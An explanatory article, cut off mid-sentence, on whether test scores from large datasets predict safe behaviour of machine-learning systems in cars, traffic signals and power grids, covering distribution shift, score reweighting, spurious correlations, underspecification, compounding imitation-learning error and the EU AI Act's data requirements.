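# Do Test Scores on Large Datasets Predict Safe Behaviour of AI Systems in Live Cities?

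## What a test score measures and what a city needs from it

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Self-driving cars depend on it to recognise what is on the road and choose a path. Engineers also use it to time traffic lights and run electricity grids. Developers first judge these systems by their scores on large sets of recorded data or in a simulator, and only later by what happens on the street.

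A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists traffic light control and power grid control as examples, along with collision avoidance in cars.

| System | What it observes | What it controls | Serious harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless car | Camera images, radar and lidar (laser ranging) signals, its own speed and position | Steering, throttle, brakes | A collision that injures or kills someone |
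| Traffic signal controller | Vehicle counts and queue lengths, the current state of the lights | Which directions get green, and for how long | A crash because people had too little time to clear the junction; an ambulance stuck in a queue |
| Power grid controller | Voltages, power flows, demand, the state of lines and generators | Generator output, switches, batteries | An overload that spreads from line to line and blacks out a district, hospitals included |

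Failures in these systems differ in how severe the harm is and how far it spreads. A car can injure people nearby within seconds. A badly timed traffic signal mostly delays people, and the National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need only the lowest of four standard levels of safety engineering, while an aircraft's electronic flight controls need the highest. A power grid failure can spread and hurt people far from the equipment that failed.

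### How a score comes about

Developers start with a collection of examples, each of which pairs an input x with the right answer y, such as a camera image with the label "pedestrian". They split the collection at random into a training set and a test set. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until the model's answers fit the labels in the training set. Developers don't use the test set until training ends, because a model could do well on familiar examples by memorising them. The model's score is the share of test examples it gets right. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a benchmark as a fixed test set that many teams share, with a single number for ranking their models.

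What developers would like to know is the risk: the average loss over every situation the model will meet, with common situations weighing more than uncommon ones. Loss is a number for how bad an answer is, in the simplest case 0 for right and 1 for wrong. Write f for the model and p(x, y) for the distribution, meaning the full mix of situations with their frequencies. Then the risk is the expected loss over that mix:

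R = E[ loss(f(x), y) ]

Nobody can compute R, since nobody has the full mix. The test score puts an average over n test examples in its place:

R̂ = (1/n) × [ loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

*Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a set of teaching notes from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, states that training and test examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution for a test score to estimate the true error rate reliably. If they are, the measured error rate on 10,000 test examples will be within about one percentage point of the true rate 95% of the time, and on a million examples it will be within about a tenth of a point. A larger dataset reduces only this random error, and doesn't correct for a mix of examples that differs from what the system will encounter in use.

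An ordinary test score estimates in-distribution performance, which is performance in situations that come from the same mix of places, times and conditions as the training data. The score depends on the mix of situations in the test. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy. Another tries it on 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, a random sample of these pets would give 90.7%. The program is the same in each case, and only the mix of animals differs. Neither tester had representative data, meaning test data whose mix of situations, including uncommon ones, matches the place and period of use.

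### When the mix changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the mix of situations in the training or test data and the mix in use. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, sorts shifts by which part of the distribution moves. One can break the distribution up in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, p(y) is how often each outcome occurs, and the bar means "given".

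Snow mainly changes the input images, by whitening verges, hiding lane markings and blurring outlines. A person in a snowstorm is still a person, so the correct answer for a given image stays the same. This is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the distribution of answers for a given input, p(y | x), does not.

A festival crowd changes how often outcomes occur. Let y record whether someone steps off the kerb in the next two seconds. That might happen in one scene in a thousand on an ordinary evening, and in one in twenty beside the festival. People who are about to step out look much as they always did, but a model trained on scenes where stepping out is rare will predict it too seldom. This is called label shift, where p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same.

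Suppose the city then bans right turns on red. The camera picks up the same junction and the same red light as last week, but the correct action has changed from "turn when clear" to "wait". This change in p(y | x), the relation between input and outcome, is called concept shift.

Real events usually involve more than one kind of shift. People in a crowd hide one another from the camera, so the festival changes the inputs as well. The distinction is still useful because it determines what a developer can fix without collecting new labelled data. Under covariate shift, a developer can correct an old score by reweighting, which means multiplying each test example's loss by the ratio of its frequency in use to its frequency in the test set. If snow makes up 1% of the test images and 10% of winter driving, each snowy image counts ten times. If the test set has no snow, the ratio is infinite and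 reweighting can't correct the score. Concept shift is harder to correct. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case in which every label flips while the inputs stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the inputs alone. A citywide turn ban without signs at the junctions is a milder example.

### A better average can be less safe

Even if the test has the right mix of scenes, the score counts every error alike, whereas the National Academies define safety risk by both how often harm occurs and how severe it is. An invented example shows how much the score and the risk can differ. Two detection systems each face 100,000 scenes. In 99,000 ordinary scenes, an error makes the car brake briefly when it doesn't need to. In the other 1,000, a pedestrian steps out of the dark, and one error in ten causes a serious injury.

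| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 99,000 ordinary scenes | 990 (1%) | 1,980 (2%) |
| Errors in 1,000 dark scenes | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| Overall accuracy | 98.91% | 98.01% |
| Serious injuries | 10 | 1 |

A leaderboard would rank A first, though A injures ten times as many people as B. If a festival raised the number of dark scenes from 1,000 to 5,000 in every 100,000, injuries from A would rise from 10 to 50. Someone watching only accuracy would hardly notice, because A's accuracy would slip to 98.55%, still above B's 98.05%.

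Ordinary training tends to produce systems like A. As the National Academies explain, statistical learning reaches a low overall error rate by trading performance on rare cases for performance on common ones. Developers can counter this by penalizing errors in dangerous scenes more heavily during training, but only if they anticipated those scenes.

The best image classifier the same committee cites labels 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard object recognition benchmark. The committee contrasts this with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The comparison is rough because mislabelling one photograph does not necessarily cause a crash. A car's cameras capture the same pedestrian in many successive images, the car may have radar as well, and the committee advises building systems that are more reliable than their parts. But errors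 across successive images can also compound. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software had switched between the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking.

### From predictions to actions

A label has no effect until a rule acts on it. A system's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into an action, written as a function π from states S to actions A. A car's policy might turn camera images into steering, and a signal controller's might turn queue lengths into the next green light.

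A policy trained by imitation learning copies recorded expert behaviour. Good drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back from it. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of driving systems, describes how a policy that strays from what the expert did can enter states that are rare in its training data, and its errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

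In reinforcement learning, the policy learns without an expert. It tries actions, collects rewards or penalties, and gradually shifts towards whatever earns the most reward over time. This usually happens in a simulator first, because a car could crash while learning. The trained policy can perform extremely well, but only in conditions close to those it trained in. The National Academies report that a drone trained this way beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew it after the track changed slightly.

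There are two ways to test a driving policy. Open-loop evaluation scores its outputs against recorded data, and those outputs don't affect what happens next. Even if the policy would have swerved, the next frame shows the road from where the human driver was. These tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, points out that they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover. Closed-loop evaluation lets the policy act, in simulation or reality, so its actions affect what happens next. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that the two methods can rank the same driving systems differently.

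A system's own actions can also cause distribution shift. If a signal controller speeds up one avenue, more drivers may start using it, and the traffic counts the controller was trained on will then be out of date.

### The conditions a system is meant for

Developers usually state the conditions in which a system is meant to work, called its operational design domain. For a car, *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) lists road types, traffic, weather, light and the areas the car may enter. A narrow domain might be dry motorways in daytime.

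The domain is the developer's written description of what the system should handle, and the model may have learned to handle only part of it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a traffic sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, and the developer never claimed that the detector could handle it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the model may never learn it because there are so few training images of it. The model can also miss a European sign for which the data were adequate, because the developers tuned the training for the highest overall score and accuracy on that sign suffered. In both European cases, the car misreads a sign while driving where it is meant to drive. Things that no dataset contains, such as new kinds of vehicle, also keep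 appearing in cities, including inside the domain.

### The steps from score to street

To get from a test score to the conclusion that a system is safe in a given city, one has to establish five things:

1. The system scores well on held-out data.
2. It still scores well when conditions change: in snow, beside a crowd, under a new rule.
3. It behaves well in simulation, where its actions have consequences.
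4. It behaves the same way in the real place.
5. It causes serious harm rarely enough.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones hold. A model can pass the first on summer images and fail the second in January. It can predict well in any weather and still drive badly, because small errors compound when it controls the car. The simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between a policy's performance in the simulator and in the real system, separates the third step from the fourth. Dive into Deep Learning describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on images from a video game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned the single texture the engine used for every roadside. At the fifth step, a year of good behaviour on real streets may be too little driving to show how often a rare kind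 of crash occurs.

A poor result at an early step, such as image classification, does not prove that the whole system is dangerous. A car with a mediocre image classifier might be safe if it drives slowly and has other sensors to fall back on. This is a reason to test the whole system where it will be used, but methods for doing so are underdeveloped. The National Academies found that, as of the end of 2024, researchers mostly evaluated models in isolation, usually for accuracy alone. They called the evaluation of complete systems in their place of use "largely a green field".

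## Whether the test data represent the city

A developer who has tested a pedestrian detector on 10,000 recorded cases may want to know how it would do in a rainier city. Making and labelling new recordings would take time and money. If the developer knows how often each condition occurs in the existing recordings and in that city, reweighting the old results is cheaper.

### Reweighting a score for another city

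Each test case x gets a weight, the ratio of its live frequency to its test frequency:

w(x) = p_live(x) / p_test(x)

The reweighted error is the average of weight times loss:

R̂_live = (1/n) × [ w(x₁) × loss₁ + … + w(xₙ) × lossₙ ]

Here are some invented figures for the detector.

| | Dry | Wet night |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test cases | 9,500 | 500 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 4% |
| Share of the test set | 95% | 5% |
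| Share of driving in the new city | 70% | 30% |
| Weight | 0.70 / 0.95 ≈ 0.74 | 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 |

The detector's overall error rate on the original test is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%. The same detector's error rate in the new city is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 4% = 1.27%, more than four times as high.

The new figure is less precise than the old one, because it depends heavily on only 500 wet-night cases. Statisticians summarise this loss with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

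n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In this example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares add up to about 23,160, so n_eff is 100,000,000 / 23,160, or about 4,300. This is less than half the size of the test set.

Even 4,300 is too high here, because the formula uses only the weights and doesn't account for where the errors occur. Nearly all of them occur on wet nights. Calculating the sampling error directly gives a margin of plus or minus 0.5 percentage points around the 1.27% estimate (at 95% confidence). The developer could have got the same precision from about 1,800 cases recorded in the new city.

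Reweighting also assumes that the error rate within each condition is the same across cities. "Wet night" might mean drizzle on well-lit roads in one city and heavy rain on unlit roads in another. The developer can divide the conditions more finely, but then each has fewer test cases. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which leaves about ten test cases for each on average. The developer must also know p_live. Weather records show how often it rains at night, but no public record shows how often people step out between parked vans.

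### Missing conditions, and more of the same data

Suppose that 2% of driving in the new city takes place in snow, and that no test case includes snow. Reweighting can't fill this gap, so the developer can only calculate the lowest and highest possible overall error rates. The rate would be 0.98 × 1.27%, or 1.24%, if the detector never erred in snow, and 3.24% if it always did.

The effective sample size does not reveal this, because it is calculated only from cases in the test set. The average weight is a better check. It should be 1, but here it would be 0.98, because 2% of the city's driving has no counterpart in the test set. This check works only if the developer included snow when estimating p_live.

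A bigger dataset with the same 95-to-5 mix would make the 0.295% figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 1.27%. The extra wet nights would improve the reweighted estimate, but adding only wet nights would be more efficient. If the developer adds 500 cases in the usual mix, only 25 are wet nights, and the margin on the 1.27% figure narrows from 0.52 to 0.50 points. If all 500 are wet nights, it narrows to 0.37 points. Recordings from a place where it never snows will not include snow, however many the developer adds.

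### Whether scores still rank models correctly

A city choosing between suppliers may only need to know that the model with the best test score would also be the best on its own streets, not the exact error rate. In 2021 there seemed to be strong evidence that it would be.

Theory offered little help. A standard result limits how much a model's accuracy can change between two distributions, D and D′:

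| acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f) | ≤ d(D, D′)

Here d is a distance between the distributions. One such distance, total variation, is the share of cases one would have to replace to turn one mix into the other. In the rain example it is 0.25, so in theory accuracy could change by up to 25 percentage points, but it changed by about one. Almost any ranking of models is possible within a limit that loose.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked at what happens in practice. They trained more than 3,000 models, tested each on held-out data from its training distribution and again on shifted data, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Before fitting a line, they stretched both axes with the probit transform. This replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7%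 becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes about 3. The stretching matters because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight trend would otherwise have to bend near the top. The fitted line is

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(test accuracy) + b

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, and a and b are constants for a given pair of datasets.

The fit was often very close. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on new photographs that other researchers had collected by nearly the same procedure. It was 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images, even though the shifted images came from later years and the score was each model's accuracy in the region of the world where it did worst. Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but their ranking stayed the same.

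More training data of the same kind improved models but only moved them further along the same line. Miller and colleagues found this when they trained classifiers on 1% to 80% of a standard image collection. Longer training and different settings also moved models along the line.

In some cases the pattern was weak. When models that identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras were tested on cameras in new locations, R² was 0.88 for models first trained on ImageNet and 0.54 for the others. The pattern was weakest for models that detected tumours in tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% on images from a new hospital that stained and scanned its samples differently. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread.

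A new city with different cameras might resemble the satellite images or the new hospital, and nobody can tell which from the original test score. None of these experiments involved traffic, but they showed that a better test score often goes with better performance elsewhere, across many types of model and several real changes in the data.

### When a better score goes with worse results

The main threat to this pattern is a spurious correlation, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays from the chest tubes that doctors had already inserted to treat many of the patients. Such a model could miss patients who have not yet been treated. A pedestrian detector could similarly come to depend on crossing stripes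 and miss people who cross elsewhere.

Models use such cues even when they don't need them. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, trained a classifier on coloured images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape was enough to determine the right answer, but its colour usually matched the answer too. At test time they reversed the link between colour and answer. The more closely the two had matched in training, the worse the classifier did.

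A spurious cue alone does not necessarily change the ranking of models. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the ranking reversed only when training labels were also wrong. They trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the type of object was linked to the region of the world, and corrupted labels with a probability of one half. Among models that had memorised all the training data, including the wrong labels, those with higher test accuracy did worse on the shifted images. Without the wrong labels, models with higher test accuracy did better on the shifted images, as is usual. This trend also held, though more weakly, among models that had not memorised all the training data.

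A small example shows how memorising can do this. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to whether the total is positive. Suppose it classifies an image correctly with a total of 2, but to fit the wrong labels it has also put weights of 0.1 on irrelevant features. If a shift moves each of those features by one unit in the harmful direction, the total falls by 0.1 per feature. With 10 such features, the total falls to 1 and the answer stays correct, but with 30 it falls to −1 and the answer flips. Sanyal and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, the probability of an error after the shift is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses.

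More training data can make a model less accurate on a shifted distribution, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. In simulations with a linear classifier and some wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on the familiar distribution and lowered it on the shifted one. But corrupting labels with a probability of one half is extreme, and in a separate experiment with coloured digits, the trend reversed only at the higher noise levels. These results show that the ranking can reverse and explain how, but they don't establish how often this happens with carefully labelled traffic data.

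Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most popular benchmarks lack the kind of shift that would make spurious cues harmful. If a cue that helped on the ordinary test became misleading on the shifted one, models that depended on it would gain accuracy on the first test and lose it on the second. Higher accuracy on the ordinary test should then not strongly predict higher accuracy on the shifted test, but on most of these benchmarks it does. The images may still contain spurious cues, as long as the cues keep pointing to the right answer.

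If this is right, a model's good result on such a benchmark is no evidence that it would work when a cue fails. The argument limits what one can infer from the correlations that Miller and colleagues measured, without refuting them, because researchers had measured them mostly where spurious cues did little damage. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* suggests looking for better tests in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the usual associations. Recordings of a city from before and after a major bridge closed might work.

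Models that score higher on familiar data can also score higher on a shifted test set overall, yet do worse on a large part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for such subsets. They trained 1,800 models to find abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. Across all the images, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86. Their search found a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, for which the correlation was −0.60. Models that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate on this subset, and the remaining quarter of the images raised the overall correlation.

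The researchers searched for the most unfavourable images, so some decline in the correlation was inevitable. Two checks suggest that the result is more than an artefact. The researchers confirmed it on models they hadn't used in the search, and randomly chosen groups of images kept the strong positive correlation. The hardest images gave correlations near zero, so the search hadn't simply picked those. The groups found by the search varied a lot in size, though, and in a dataset of photographs and drawings the largest one made up only 6% of the shifted images.

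Among wildlife camera photographs, the search tended to select infrared images and partly hidden animals, while the images it left out tended to show animals in daylight in the centre of the frame. Darkness and obstructed views also matter for pedestrian detection. A developer would have to score dark scenes separately to find out whether detectors that are better overall do worse on dark streets.

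Testing a model on a city's own footage requires labels, and most of that footage is usually unlabelled. Some methods try to estimate performance without labels, for instance from how confident a model is or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations, where a developer most needs a reliable estimate. The methods worked much better when the researchers removed the strong spurious correlation by grouping images by category instead. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was then between 0.64 and 0.79.

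### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if all the labels are correct, a test score may not show which of several models is safest. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models the developer gets.

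A simple epidemic model illustrates the idea. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference, not β or D separately. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 1.2 and D = 1. Both fit the early data equally well, but at its peak the ten-day illness would have about 30% of the population infected, and the one-day illness about 1.5%.

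D'Amour and colleagues checked whether this occurs in image recognition by training the same network on ImageNet 50 times. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the training images. They then tested all 50 networks on distorted images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings.

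| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between the 50 networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks scored almost the same on ordinary images. On pixelated images their scores differed about 24 times as much, and a network's ordinary score did not reliably predict its rank on the distorted images. The distortions were at their most severe setting, so the low averages overstate the effect of a slightly dirty lens. The differences between networks matter more than the averages, because the developer could not see them in the ordinary scores.

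A larger network that had first trained on a far bigger image collection did much better, averaging 55.5% on pixelated images. Bigger and more varied training data can therefore help. But 30 versions of this network still differed on images with changed contrast, where their scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

The same thing happened with a medical system, meant for real use, that looked for eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed only in how the last stage of training started, but their accuracy varied more on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from the new camera, but the difference in spread was larger than chance would readily explain (p = 0.007). Calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right, was also affected.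 Two of the versions had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

These results are compatible with a close-fitting line. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and across a range that wide the better model usually stays better. The 50 networks all had nearly the same ordinary accuracy, so a line would predict nearly the same result for each of them. A city choosing between suppliers is probably closer to the situation of the 50 networks, since it will look only at products that already score well. It can use test scores to rule out poor models, but to choose among the good ones it needs tests in its own conditions.

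Underspecification also matters after the purchase. If a supplier retrains its model on the same data by the same method, the new version may get the same score but behave differently in heavy rain. The city would have to repeat the tests in its own conditions for each new version.

### Designed shifts in recorded traffic

Most of this evidence comes from photographs, satellite images and medical scans. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, applied the same question to trajectory prediction, in which a model forecasts where road users will go over the next few seconds. They took about 45,000 scenes from a dataset recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo. Instead of collecting new data, they sorted the scenes by some property, withheld one extreme for testing and trained on the rest. They did this in three ways:

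- They counted the road users in each scene that people had judged irrelevant to the car's behaviour. The test used the 15% of scenes with the most of them, and deleted these road users from the recording. Ideally, the forecast for the car should stay the same.
- They scored each scene for how much danger the car had to anticipate, such as several vehicles about to cross its path, and withheld the top 15%.
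- They grouped scenes by road layout and withheld the most distinctive groups, which were mostly long, straight roads with few junctions.

The researchers also split the scenes at random for comparison. Each model produced six possible paths. The distance error is how far the closest of the six ended from the true position. A miss is a scene in which none of the six came close enough to the truth. A "collision" is a forecast path that came within 25 centimetres of another road user's recorded path, not an actual crash. The table gives the five models' average change from familiar scenes to the test scenes.

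| Test scenes | Distance error | Miss rate | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | +0.6% | +1.3% | −0.2% |
| Irrelevant road users deleted | +21% | +26% | −22% |
| More danger to anticipate | +11% | +2% | +26% |
| Unfamiliar road layouts | +13% | +9% | −5% |

A developer who used a random split would have seen almost no decline in performance on any of the three measures, but all three designed shifts caused substantial declines. The dangerous scenes raised the collision rate more than any other shift did. Someone who looked only at misses or distances would have thought these scenes were the mildest of the three shifts, because the miss rate hardly moved and the distance error rose only about half as much as it did when irrelevant road users disappeared.

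The choice of measure affects the ranking too. In the dangerous scenes, the model Wayformer had an average distance error of 2.4 metres, against 3.3 for a smaller model, AutoBot. But 6.6% of Wayformer's scenes contained a collision, compared with 3.2% of AutoBot's. AutoBot's collision rate rose by 45% from familiar to dangerous scenes, the largest rise of any model, but was still the lowest in the dangerous scenes. The size of a model's relative decline therefore doesn't show whether it is safe or how it compares with its rivals.

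Unfamiliarity probably explains a good part of the decline, though dangerous scenes may also be harder for any model, even one trained on similar scenes. The study includes a rough check of difficulty, a very simple model that uses only the car's own past movement. In the dangerous scenes, its collision rate rose by 8%, while those of the four larger models rose by between 21% and 45%. On the unfamiliar road layouts, the simple model's distance error fell by 5%, which suggests that the roads were easy, yet the larger models' errors rose by between 8% and 37%. A cleaner test would train the same models with and without such scenes and compare them on the same recordings.

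A more serious weakness is that Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split. They attribute all the differences to the shifts, but D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can alter results on unfamiliar data. The average over five models is more trustworthy than any single comparison, such as the one between Wayformer and AutoBot. All the scenes also come from one company's recordings, so the study is a milder test than moving a planner to a new city or a signal controller to many different intersections.

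### What EU law asks of the data

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires representative data for high-risk AI systems, although this requirement doesn't apply yet. Annex III of the Act lists uses it treats as high-risk, including AI systems that serve as safety components in managing road traffic or supplying electricity.

Article 10 requires the data that suppliers use for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, so the supplier has to consider p_live as well as p_test. For example, a signal controller for a northern city would need data that reflect its winters.

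Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and maintain it throughout their lifetime. Suppliers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in their surroundings. Those that keep learning in use must limit the risk that their biased outputs feed back into later decisions.

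The articles set no minimum number of wet nights and no maximum error rate in snow, and they don't require a supplier to report results for the worst condition separately. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, cites the delay as one reason for simplifying the law's implementation.

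The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its preamble, a system has a safety function if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if it is intended solely to improve performance, service efficiency or convenience. A supplier that sells a traffic-signal controller only to shorten queues, or a grid controller only to cut costs, could therefore argue that the data requirements don't apply, even if poor control could endanger people.

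Driverless cars come under separate vehicle approval rules. According to the amending regulation, most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to products in this group, but the laws for each sector will eventually contain corresponding requirements, including those on data and accuracy.

The AI Act's requirements for the systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into certain products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Until 2 December 2027, the Act does not oblige the supplier of a traffic or electricity system to show that its test data represent the place where the system will run.

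## From predicting traffic to driving in it

Test data can leave out the situations that a driving system's own actions create, even if it matches the city's weather, roads and crowds. A policy that copies good drivers has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, so one mistake tends to lead to others. Open-loop tests can't measure this problem, which is called compounding error.

### How small mistakes grow

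Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a policy chooses a different action from the expert's in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. Let each step of a drive cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. Then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square comes from adding up the steps that each possible first mistake would spoil. The chance of a first mistake at any step is about ε. In the worst case the policy never recovers, so a mistake at the first step spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is about ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1), or εT²/2. If the policy recovered immediately after each mistake, the number would be only εT.

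Take an invented car that makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong.

| | 30-second drive | 5-minute drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions | 300 | 3,000 |
| Expected bad steps if the car always recovers at once | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Expected bad steps if the car never recovers | 4.5 | 408 |
| Limit given by T²ε | 9 | 900 |

The car that recovers from errors and the car that doesn't would both score 99.99% in an open-loop test. But when the drive is ten times as long, the car that recovers has ten times as many bad steps as on the original drive, while the other has about 90 times as many.

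More recordings of good driving don't necessarily help. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a program to steer a kart in a video game, on a track that floats in space. When the program only copied a human expert, extra laps of expert driving did not reduce how often it fell off. The laps were all very similar and included few examples of recovering from a mistake. The researchers then let the program steer, recorded the situations it got into, asked the expert what to do in each one, and retrained the program on all the data so far. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off.

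In theory, this method makes the extra cost grow with T instead of T², if an expert could recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps. It is hard to use on real streets because a half-trained policy could hurt someone, and because developers can no longer consult the drivers in an existing dataset. Developers can instead add artificial deviations to recorded drives, as in ChauffeurNet, a system that Guan and colleagues describe.

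Quadratic growth is a worst case, and later theory suggests it can sometimes be avoided. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed policies trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more the less probability it gave to the expert's action, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* They assumed that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, that the policy applies one rule throughout the drive, and that the policy's design is flexible enough to copy the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, the number of recorded drives needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to T, not T². Human drivers don't fit the first assumption well, since two people may handle the same junction differently. Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when the expert's choices vary.

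Their more favourable result is also about how much data training needs, so it doesn't help someone who wants to predict how the car will drive from a measured error rate alone. For that person the T² limit still applies, and some tasks come close to reaching it.

Steering may be worse still, because a steering angle can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that on some tasks with continuous actions, errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert demonstrations are arbitrarily long. For example, if a deviation grew by 5% at every step, one centimetre would become 1.3 metres after 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second. These theorems show that errors can compound, but only experiments can show how often they do in driving.

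### Which open-loop scores predict simulated driving

Researchers at Bosch looked for an answer in results that other teams had already published. Their study, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, pairs the open-loop scores of driving systems with their closed-loop scores on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. A system's driving score on a route is the share of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The researchers compared the scores by rank correlation:

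ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The result is 1 if the systems rank in the same order on both tests, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The traditional open-loop measure is the distance between the path a system proposes and the path the human driver took. If this distance predicted driving well, ρ would be close to −1, because smaller errors would go with higher driving scores. For seven systems, the study reports a ρ of −0.36, although the scores it lists give −0.14. Neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few systems. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score.

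One reason is that a car mostly continues what it is already doing. The Bosch researchers cite earlier work in which a simple network, given only the car's speed and acceleration and nothing about the road or other road users, achieved some of the best open-loop results on a popular dataset.

A newer open-loop test, NAVSIM, did much better. A system proposes a path for the next four seconds, and a program checks it for collisions and other problems while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

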